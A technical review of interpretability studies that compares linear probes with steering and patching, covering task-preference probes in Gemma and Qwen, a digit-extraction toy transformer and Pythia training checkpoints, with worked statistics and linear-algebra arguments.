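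The probe predicts that task A will be chosen over task B if A's score minus B's is positive. It scores each task from that task's own prompt, never from a pair.

Training a linear probe directly on pairs would make little difference. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that a linear score for the difference between two items is always the difference between their separate scores. It therefore cannot show whether a model stores preferences item by item or only as comparisons. Kirin had earlier argued that models store them as comparisons, based on inflated accuracies in predicting which of two replies a person preferred. A nonlinear reader's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 64.7% after correction, because it had learned to favour the first reply and the original test always put the preferred reply first. A linear probe's accuracy fell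 from 84.5% to 61.5%, because its original test set contained mirror images of its training pairs. Gilg and colleagues' probe avoids both errors because it reads one task at a time and they tested it on new tasks.

Pairwise accuracy also depends on how far apart the items in each pair are. Suppose that utilities and probe scores are normally distributed and correlate at r = 0.867, the result for Gemma. For two tasks whose utilities are Δ standard deviations apart, the chance that the probe orders them correctly is

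Φ(rΔ / √(2(1 − r²))).

| Pairs tested | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations apart | 55 |
| 0.5 apart | 73 |
| 1 apart | 89 |
| 2 apart | 99 |
| Chosen at random | 83 |
| One task from the top third, one from the bottom third | 98 |

The same probe could thus score 55% or 99%, depending on the pairs. Some experiments have good reasons to use easy pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) took its main comparisons from the top and bottom thirds of each model's ranking because it tested whether large differences in utility act as incentives. But a probe's accuracy on such pairs would be weak evidence of how well it orders similar tasks. Pairwise accuracy can be converted to Kendall's tau only if it is measured on all pairs or a random sample of them.

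Close pairs lower a probe's accuracy. In the earlier report, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 predicted only 77% of choices, while the formula gives 83% for random pairs. The selection of close pairs may explain part of this gap. Noise in the choices explains another part, since even the fitted utilities matched only about 87% of them.

Two scorers with the same pairwise accuracy can also produce rankings of different quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges of text that all agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell mostly on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings. One remedy is to report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs. Another is to weight harder comparisons more heavily, which typically lowers the score. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (2022) does this for measures of the distance between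 collections of text.

Gilg and colleagues mainly report Pearson correlations, which depend on the range of tasks but not on a choice of pairs. Gemma strongly favours mathematics and fiction and strongly avoids harmful requests, so a probe could get a fairly high correlation just by detecting the topic.

### Topic, content or preference

To test this, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and applied it to the one left out. They repeated this for every topic and pooled the predictions. They also tested Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model from Alibaba.

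| Correlation between probe score and utility | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The drops are small, so the probe has learned more than a list of favoured topics. It could still be using descriptions that apply across topics, such as whether a task is difficult or could hurt someone.

To address that possibility, Gilg and colleagues used a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, as another baseline. A text encoder turns a text into a vector representing its content. They trained a linear probe on these vectors to predict the same utilities. It did worse than the probes on both language models, and the gap was wider for left-out topics.

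The strength of this evidence depends on the encoder. The earlier report used a much smaller one, which scored 0.35 on left-out topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. After a reader objected that this baseline was too weak, the author tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which did almost as well as a probe on Gemma before its assistant training, which scored 0.63. A better encoder might close more of the gap. Gemma may also represent the content of a task more fully than the encoder does, so the probe's higher score does not prove that it reads a preference.

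Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed is a stronger test. With prompts such as "you adore cheese" or the opposite, the change in the probe's score for tasks about the targeted subject correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether one sentence expressed liking or dislike for a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task about that subject had the largest change in probe score among 50 tasks.

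### An evil persona

A prompt can also give the model a whole character. Gilg and colleagues wrote six such characters, including an evil one who enjoys cruelty, and fitted new utilities to the choices the model made in each role. They call the model's behaviour without such a prompt "the Assistant".

The probe trained on the Assistant gave scores on activations from the evil persona's runs that correlated at +0.243 with that persona's utilities. Those utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so the probe's correlation should have been about that low if it predicted only what the Assistant would choose.

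A probe that ignores the persona could exceed −0.146, because a fixed score that correlates at 0.867 with the Assistant's utilities could correlate with the evil persona's at anything from −0.62 to 0.37. But to reach 0.243, the probe's errors about the Assistant would have to correlate at 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's utilities that the Assistant's do not predict. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so the probe's score very probably changes with the persona.

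Gilg and colleagues also observed such a change directly. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions, added a reply that did what was asked, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. With the Assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower on average, and with the evil persona they scored 1.15 higher. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful versions lower in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01. This reversal occurred only on Gemma at the end of the reply, while on Qwen, and at the end of the user's message on both models, the difference only shrank.

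The amount of shared information is modest, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. The correlation also seems to depend on the setup. The earlier report tested the same character with a probe from layer 31, a different token and different tasks, and found −0.16. Across all 42 ways of training on one of the seven roles and testing on another, the probe's correlation averaged about 0.44 and was higher than the correlation between the two roles' utilities. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, probes transferred between it and the Assistant at only −0.10 and 0.05. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas". The later version claims only that some preference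 information transfers, which fits these results better.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt and intervened at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers. They added the probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens (the steered task) and subtracted it at the other's. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. As they raised the strength from −0.06 to +0.06 times the average activation's length, the chance that the model chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

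Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. Steering both with the same direction from the Assistant's probe also worked for the six personas, moving the choice from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction does more than strengthen the prompt's effect.

The researchers chose the layer using a separate set of 50 pairs, two of which also appeared in the main test, and chose the range of strengths after seeing the results. The exact figures may therefore slightly overstate the effect, but these choices alone could hardly produce a swing from 1% to 99%.

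The result shows that the direction can control which task the model does, but it is less clear whether the direction represents liking. A reader of the earlier report suggested that it might instead mark what the model is likely to write about next. Gilg and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out every explanation based on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

### A higher correlation on Qwen, with almost no steering effect

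Qwen's probes had higher correlations than Gemma's, but steering along Qwen's direction had a weaker effect in a small test by Gilg and colleagues, which used ten pairs and six layers. The largest swing on Qwen was 0.06, at layer 38, where the probe's correlation was 0.946. The corresponding swing on Gemma was 0.94, at a layer where the correlation was 0.874. Raising the steering strength on Qwen to as much as twice the average activation's length gave swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no clear trend.

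Ten pairs are too few to measure a small effect, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have shown up. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that steering with a single direction works less well on such models. Another method might still show that Qwen uses the information. So far, the evidence that the probe's direction can control choices comes only from Gemma.

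### Reading at layer 32, steering at layer 23

On Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. Steering was effective mainly from layer 17 to layer 26 and had little effect after layer 35, although preferences were still easy to read in those late layers. Preferences were also partly readable at layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6, where the network has done little beyond looking up the words.

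Patching suggests why the layers differ. Gilg and colleagues gave the model the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. If that activation holds the choice, the model should switch tasks. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed the choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 onward.

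This fits a sequence in which the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, moves the result to the end of the message around layers 25 to 27, and finishes using it there by layer 35. Steering the task tokens after that transfer is too late to affect the choice. The probe's position also matters, because Gilg and colleagues trained it at the end of the message but steered at the task tokens.

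The copied activation seems to hold both the position of the chosen task and its identity. In a further test, patching all layers changed 84% of choices when the two prompts contained the same tasks, but only 31% when the second prompt contained unrelated tasks, so that only the position could carry over.

The measured effect of steering can depend heavily on the setup. In the earlier report, the probe came from layer 31 and had nearly the same correlation, 0.86, but steering moved the choice by only about 17 percentage points. Besides using a different layer, that experiment used weaker steering and only pairs on which the model did not always choose the same task. On some of those pairs, the choice varied because the model always picked whichever task came first. A researcher who had run only that experiment would have concluded that the direction had a weak effect.

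### Does the unsteered model need this direction?

Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma depends on the probe's direction in normal use by deleting that direction from the activations at every token, at one or more layers, and having Gemma choose again. Between 98% and 99% of its choices stayed the same, even when they deleted the direction at layer 23.

One likely reason is that other directions carry similar information. When the researchers used INLP to delete one probe direction after another, the correlation barely fell on familiar topics but collapsed after the first deletion on left-out topics. So the original direction carries most of the information that generalises, but the other directions may carry enough for the model to choose between ordinary tasks. The strength of the steering may also matter. If ordinary tasks differ along this direction by much less than the researchers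 added, the direction could have a large effect under steering and a small one in normal use.

The control, deleting a random direction, changed more choices than deleting the preference direction did, leaving only about 75% to 96% of them the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that random deletions disrupt some of the directions the model uses. But Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, so a random direction typically accounts for only about 1.4% of an activation's length. It is unclear why removing so little would change up to a quarter of the choices. A better test of what the unsteered model relies on would be to delete a larger set of preference-related directions together, with a control that removes equally large parts of the activations.

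## Intermediate results that are readable but not passed on: a digit-extraction transformer

When a formula gives the steps of an arithmetic problem, researchers can list the intermediate results to look for in a network. They can't do this for Gemma-3-27B's choice between two tasks, because nobody knows which steps the model ought to take. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers on an arithmetic problem with a known formula, and linear probes recovered every step. Darade and Thorat then tested whether the network passes those results on to the positions where it produces the answer.

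### One digit of a number in another base

The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and returns one digit of N written in base B. Digit positions count from the right, starting at 0. The formula is

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. Take N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2:

1. The power Bᴰ is 7² = 49.
2. The quotient N/Bᴰ is 500/49, or about 10.2.
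3. Rounding down gives 10.
4. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the answer.

This is correct, since 500 is 1313 in base 7 (343 + 3 × 49 + 7 + 3).

The network receives the prompt one character at a time, as "N 5 0 0 B 0 7 D 2 O", and then produces the two characters "03". In this type of transformer, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the token that holds the value of D (here "2") is the first with access to all three inputs. We call its place in the sequence the D position. Only two later positions matter for the answer: the marker "O", where the network predicts the first answer digit, and that first digit, where it predicts the second. We call these the output positions.

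Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random weights, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They tested the networks on pairs of N and B that were not in the training data, although each number and each base had appeared there in other pairs. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

### What the probes found

The next table gives the best R² for each quantity in the formula, alongside the R² of a regression that predicts the quantity directly from N, B and D. Layers are numbered from 0.

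| Quantity | Where the probe did best | Probe R² | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | D position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/Bᴰ | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results closely resemble the calculation by hand. The power's readability peaks first, and the quotient's slightly later, both at the first position with access to all three inputs. The answer is most readable in the last layer, at an output position. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that the network computes the quotient at the D position and sends it to the output positions, which then work out the remainder.

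The regression on the raw inputs rules out one simple explanation, that each quantity is close to a weighted sum of N, B and D. But this baseline is easy to beat, because it has only three weights and a constant, while each probe can use 384 activation entries.

Untrained networks are a harder baseline to beat, as they were for BERT. Probes on the same networks with their initial random weights recovered the intermediate quantities well, sometimes nearly as well as after training. Darade and Thorat report how much of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect 1 training closed. It closed 98% of the gap for Bᴰ at layer 0 and 89% for the answer in the last layer. For the quotients at the D position it closed at most about 33%, which implies that the untrained network's R² at layer 2 was already around 0.94 or higher. So the quotient's high score is mostly not evidence of something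 the network learned.

The scores are also weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, the quotient is N when D is 0 and usually far smaller when D is larger. In base 10, with D evenly spread from 0 to 3, a predictor that gave N correctly for D = 0 and one constant for every other D would have an R² of 0.99. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't show that the quotient is readable when the network would have to divide to get it. Second, the probes' training and test data came from the same ten bases, so the same few dozen values of Bᴰ occurred in both, and a probe with 384 weights could memorise many of them.

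### Blocking attention links

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so researchers can test a pathway between two positions by blocking the attention links that connect them. They set the score of each link to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight exactly zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used this method on GPT-2 and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Blocking the links from the company's name to the last position, in a band of middle-to-upper layers, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They point out that blocking links tests where information moves, whereas an earlier patching method tested where it is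 located.

Darade and Thorat blocked the links from the D position to the two output positions, in different ranges of layers:

| Layers blocked | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83 |
| 0 | 99.83 |
| 0 to 1 | 73.08 |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85 |
| 0 to 9 (all) | 32.06 |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06 |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04 |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75 |

With every layer blocked, the output positions have no information about D, because D appears nowhere else in the prompt. Most bases allow only three or four values of D for a given number, so 32% is about what guessing would achieve.

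Layer 1 matters most. The network gets 91% right if only layers 0 and 1 are open, but 35% if only layer 0 is open. Layer 1's attention works on the activations that layer 0 produced, before the quotient is most readable at layer 2. The output positions may therefore need something simpler than the quotient, but the evidence is weak because the quotient is already quite readable in the earlier layers.

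The 99.75% also doesn't show that the intact network doesn't use the links in layers 4 to 9. They may carry the same information as the early links and become important only when the early ones are blocked. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found such a case in a model that handles both images and text. The model's comma token takes information from an answer token in two ranges of layers, and either range is enough.

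### Donors that differ in one variable

Blocking a pathway shows that it matters, but not what information it carries. Researchers can test that by patching in activations from a second input, the donor, chosen so that different hypotheses predict different answers.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy network in which a probe can read a value that the output doesn't use. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second unit. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first unit, as it would if the network added i and j first and then k. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output is 6. Replacing the first unit's value with 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, would make a network that added in stages output 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still outputs 6.

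For each prompt that the digit network answered correctly, Darade and Thorat chose three donors with different answers, one differing only in N, one only in B and one only in D. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions received from the D position with what those positions would have received in the donor's run, and changed nothing else. The example donors below are for the prompt N = 500, B = 7, D = 2, whose answer is 3.

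| Donor differs in | Example donor (N, B, D) | Predicted answer if the D position sends N/Bᴰ | Predicted answer if it sends only D | Original answers kept (%) | Donor's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 620, 7, 2 | 5 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 500, 9, 2 | 6 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500, 7, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.84 |

The result for D was guaranteed, because N and B come earlier in the prompt and are the same in both runs. Once the output positions receive everything from the donor's D position, the patched run is identical to the donor's own run, so the 99.84% is the network's accuracy on the donors.

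The N and B donors test whether the output positions use the intermediate results at the D position. With the N donor, the D position's activations come from a calculation with N = 620, whose quotient is 12.7 instead of 10.2. If the output positions relied on that quotient, many answers should have changed, but none did in any of the three networks. No answers changed with the B donor either, so the output positions don't rely on the power Bᴰ from this position. They get D from it, and N and B from elsewhere.

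Path patching replaces only what one part of a network receives from another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can test more precise claims than replacing a whole activation. One later layer may use a layer's output while another ignores it, and replacing the whole output changes what both receive. In a further test, Darade and Thorat patched the route at layer 1 alone, using a donor with a different D. This changed 68% of answers to the donor's and left 25% unchanged, although the share that changed to the donor's ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks. Layer 1 carries much of the information about D, but later layers carry some too.

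### What a position holds and what it sends

The probe and patching results are compatible because a probe can detect information that the attention heads don't pass on. Let x be the activation at the D position. An attention head sends αVx to an output position, where V is a matrix of weights fixed by training. The attention weight α also depends on x, through a second fixed matrix K. Suppose changing N changes x by δ. A probe can detect the change using any weights w for which w·δ is not zero. But if Vδ and Kδ are both zero for every head, the output position receives the same input as before.

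A researcher chooses the probe's weights to find the property, whereas training determines V and K. A position can therefore hold information that no pathway carries out of it.

The experiment doesn't show that Vδ is exactly zero here. The heads may send some information about N that later layers don't use. Darade and Thorat claim only that the route carries no "behaviorally effective" information about N or B. They measure behaviour by whole answers, so a small shift in the probabilities would not show up if the right answer remained the most probable.

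The network may hold a quotient it doesn't pass on, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A calculation that is useful at the output positions may therefore also run at the D position, where the network doesn't use the result. The untrained networks suggest a simpler reason, that random layers already mix the inputs enough for a probe to recover much of the quotient.

### A circuit with about a fifth of the links

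To test whether the network computes the quotient somewhere else in the prompt and sends it to the output from there, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention links that is enough for most of the network's accuracy. They started at the output positions and worked backwards, blocking each possible link over more and more layers. They kept a link if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than two points and blocking it in further layers lowered accuracy enough beyond that. Finally, they blocked all the other links.

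The remaining circuits had 20% of the links, counting each layer separately, and got 93.40% of answers right. The three networks' circuits shared 17 of 18 connections between positions. In the shared circuit, the digits of N, the digits of B and the value of D reach the output positions by separate routes. The circuit still works even though no link runs from N or B to the D position, so the quotient can't form there. The search gave similar results with stricter and looser thresholds.

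The circuit may not be the only one. If either of two links is enough, blocking one at a time does no damage, and the search may discard both. Accuracy also drops by six points without the discarded links, so they do something, at least in combination.

The larger gap is that nobody has worked out how the output positions get the right digit from N, B and D. They may well compute a power, a quotient and a remainder. The evidence counts against a staged calculation in which the D position supplies the quotient, but the network could still use the formula in another way.

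The training procedure may also have discouraged that staged calculation. Darade and Thorat shuffled the order of N, B and D in training. In four of the six orders, D comes before at least one of the others, so an input needed for the quotient is not yet available at D's position. Combining the inputs at the output works in all six orders, because they are always available there. A network trained with D always last might pass on the quotient.

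### Other tasks and larger models

A similar split appears in small transformers trained to close nested brackets. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could decode how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions their probe used did not lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention link between a closing bracket and its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. However, other interventions indicated that the model does use the number of open brackets to help determine where attention goes.

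Those networks had only two layers. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that late combination is enough for sums such as A + B + C in Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For almost the first half of the model's layers, they replaced each token's activation with an average over many sums containing the same token, which removed any information about the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to the others in just two layers. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it normally gets right. It therefore doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier position, although it might do so without these changes.

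Larger models can also differ in which pathway they use, even when probes give similar results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the activation at the line break after the first line. They then patched in the line-break activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to that couplet's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched at any layer, but patching the rhyme word itself worked throughout. Path patching traced most of Gemma's effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break.

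## Good directions for reading and poor directions for steering: the Pythia models

The patching test on the digit network replaced everything that one position sent to another. Steering changes an activation along only one direction, so a steering experiment with no effect may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction. Researchers often take the direction from a linear probe, assuming that the direction that best reveals a property is also good for changing it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested this assumption on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training.

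### Three measurements during training

Xun used six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints (saved copies) from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. The models did four families of tasks. One family only contrasted two answer formats, and the others added distracting cues, a learned bias against the right answer, or related but wrong patterns. For each model, checkpoint and family, Xun measured three things, which the paper calls tracks:

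- Internal readability is the AUC of a logistic probe that predicts the target variable from one layer's activations.
- Behavioural readability is the AUC of the model's own answer score. This score is the logit of a designated answer token minus the highest logit of any other token.
- Causal efficacy is the average change in the answer score when the experimenter adds the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations that the probe reads.

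Almost any edit changes the output slightly, so the third track needs a baseline. Xun added random directions of the same length at the same place and computed

z = (e − m) / σ,

where e is the effect of the probe's direction, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random directions' effects. Values of z between −2 and 2 count as no detectable effect.

The probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 for every model from the first checkpoint onward, but steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The models' own answers improved much more slowly than the probes' scores:

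| Model | AUC of the answer score, step 1,000 | AUC of the answer score, step 143,000 | Steering z, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.711 | +0.97 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.968 | −0.56 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.896 | +0.45 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

A near-perfect probe at step 1,000 is weak evidence that the models had learned the variable by then. The probe may be detecting the variable from the words of the prompt, as the sentiment probe did on a randomly initialized BERT. A probe on the weights from step 0 would show how much of the score doesn't depend on training.

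The only positive result outside the band was for the 12B model at step 8,000, where z was +2.49. By step 16,000 it was −0.31. If none of the probe directions had any special effect, the chance that at least one of 48 independent values would reach +2.49 is about 27%, so Xun sensibly draws no conclusion from this result. The 12B model at step 8,000 also gave +2.04 on a separate set of items, but that doesn't rule out luck, because the test compares directions, and an irrelevant direction that happens to raise the answer score will probably raise it on new items too.

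The four negative results are harder to dismiss. They all come from the first 2,000 steps, and z is negative for all six models at both step 1,000 and step 2,000. If the signs were coin tosses, the probability of all 12 being negative would be 1 in 4,096. Pushing the activations towards the right answer early in training seems to have made the models slightly less likely to give it. But the effects were tiny, and the average change in the answer score did not exceed 0.016 for any model at any checkpoint.

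According to Xun's subtitle, representations "become readable before they become causal". The claim that they become readable is well supported, but steering along the probe's direction didn't work reliably at any checkpoint, so there is no later point at which they became causal. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases, but those cases were counted because their milestones came in the expected order. A smaller replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, found the same general pattern with weaker effects.

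### Does the model ignore the variable?

Xun attributes this to the later layers using the variable less and less. As evidence, Xun compares the effect of steering with headroom, C, which is the typical size of the activation's component along the probe's direction. In the 12B model, C grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last, where the effect of steering was only about 0.1% of C.

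But dividing by C is misleading. Suppose the later layers respond linearly, so that an edit of length 1 changes the answer score by e. The model's own component, of typical size C, then contributes about C × e to the score. If e stays the same while C grows, so does the contribution. For the final 12B model, e was about 0.0023, so the contribution was about 0.005. That is still very small, which supports the claim that this direction matters little, but it doesn't show that the model relies on it less and less.

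Some edits may also have been too weak to have an effect. In the 12B model, an edit of length 1 was 26 times the typical component at step 1,000, but less than half the typical component at the end of training. Xun tried edits of several strengths, and none had an effect where the standard test had found no effect, so weak edits probably don't fully explain those results.

The models' answers are stronger evidence against the idea that they ignore the variable. In the three largest models, the final answer score had an AUC between 0.896 and 0.968, so it almost certainly depends on the variable or on something closely correlated with it. Either the information reaches the output without passing through the activations that Xun edited, or it passes through them and the probe's direction is a poor way to change it.

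### The best direction for reading and the direction in which activations move

Suppose that activations have mean μ₁ when a property is present and μ₀ when it is absent. Let Δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which describes how the units vary together when the property stays fixed. A probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·Δ, and its scores have variance wᵀΣw within each class. The best reader makes the gap as large as possible compared with the spread, so it maximises

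(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δ, and therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ.

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, no other score has a higher AUC. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions with high variance within each class and increases it on directions with low variance.

Steering should imitate how an activation changes when the property changes. In this model, an activation is x = μ₀ + yΔ + noise, where y is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. Changing y from 0 to 1 while keeping the noise fixed moves the activation by exactly Δ, the difference of the class means. In real data, Δ may also include other properties that differ between the two sets of examples. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced the mean difference as a probe, called "mass-mean probing", and found that it identified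 truth directions better than other linear probes.

Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and Δ an activation pattern. Their covariance correction turns w = Σ⁻¹Δ back into a multiple of Δ. The two point the same way if, for instance, the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every unit, which is rarely true of real recordings.

### An output that uses s but does not respond to its best reader

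The pair of units in which a probe cancels noise also shows why this matters for steering. Let

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n,

where s is +1 or −1 and n is independent noise. The direction (1, −1) reads s perfectly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. To get this direction from the formula, give each unit a little extra noise of variance ε so that Σ has an inverse, and let v be the variance of n. Then Δ = (2, 0) and

Σ⁻¹Δ ∝ (v + ε, −v),

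which approaches (1, −1) as ε shrinks. The mean difference points along (1, 0), because changing s changes only x₁.

Suppose the network's output is x₁ + x₂, which equals s + 2n. The output depends on s, because changing s from −1 to +1 raises it by 2. But adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the activation leaves the output unchanged, because the changes to x₁ and x₂ cancel. Deleting the direction (1, −1) also leaves the output unchanged. LEACE, which takes the covariance into account, would instead turn the activation into (n, n) and remove s from the output.

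Other outputs give other results:

| Output | Effect of raising s by 1 | Effect of adding (1, −1) | Effect of adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the output is x₁ + 2x₂, it rises with s, but steering towards a higher s lowers it. A similar effect could explain the early negative results in Pythia. If the output is x₂, it doesn't depend on s at all, but steering along the probe's direction still changes it. The test can therefore give false positives as well as false negatives.

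An output can be accurate even if adding the best direction for reading doesn't change it. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.38, x₁ + x₂ separates the two values of s with an AUC of 0.97, about the same as the final Pythia-2.8B. A network trained only to report s would eventually learn to subtract the noise, and adding (1, −1) would then steer its output. But Pythia was trained to predict ordinary text, and noise for one task may be necessary information for another.

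### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between the two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction takes full account of the covariance. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δ. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class, and tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus Δ itself.

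The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions. The main concepts were truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. A larger edit usually has a larger effect, so the study compared directions at a fixed side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. This is fairer than using edits of equal length because typical activations had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. An edit of length 1 would be substantial in Llama but negligible in Gemma.

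In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δ than the best probing direction was. Probing worked best at τ or 3τ, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.98, while steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ. A test at ten depths in each model gave the same order in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference hardly steered.

The loss in steering effect from using a good probe direction is less consistent. The next table gives the effect of steering with λ = τ divided by the effect of steering with Δ. In the original experiment, the probe and the steering test used different texts. For sentiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering test used a prompt made of the first 24 words and "Overall, the experience was". A second experiment used matching texts.

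| Concept | Model | Relative effect, original texts | Relative effect, matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The 1.30 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker comparison, because the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 with the new texts. For sentiment, the probe's direction looked much better for steering with the original texts than with matched texts.

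The angle between the direction at τ and Δ explains much of the lost steering effect. Their cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, so most of the push was not along Δ. Pushing along the direction at τ also had a smaller side effect, so Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. If only the part of the push along Δ matters, the relative effect should be the cosine multiplied by this factor. For truthfulness, this predicts 0.38 in Llama, 0.33 in Qwen and 0.33 in Gemma. The measured values were 0.21, 0.25 and 0.64, so the prediction is roughly right for Llama and Qwen but too low for Gemma.

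Gemma is also the clearest example of the opposite mismatch. Its mean difference had an AUC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it steered the model on both. A researcher who chose directions by probe accuracy would have rejected it.

### Moving directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models. They fitted a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's on neutral text, so a push δ in A becomes Mδ in B. Transferring a probe w from A to B requires the reverse map, M′, which converts B's activation h into A's space before w is applied. Since w·(M′h) = (M′ᵀw)·h, the transferred probe is M′ᵀw.

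Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and kept a smaller share than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is only modest evidence that directions for reading a concept transfer better between models than directions for steering it. AUC understates losses near its ceiling of 1, and on a scale without that ceiling the mean differences did worse in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, with an R² between 0.13 and 0.47, which may have weakened the steering effect of the transferred mean differences. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

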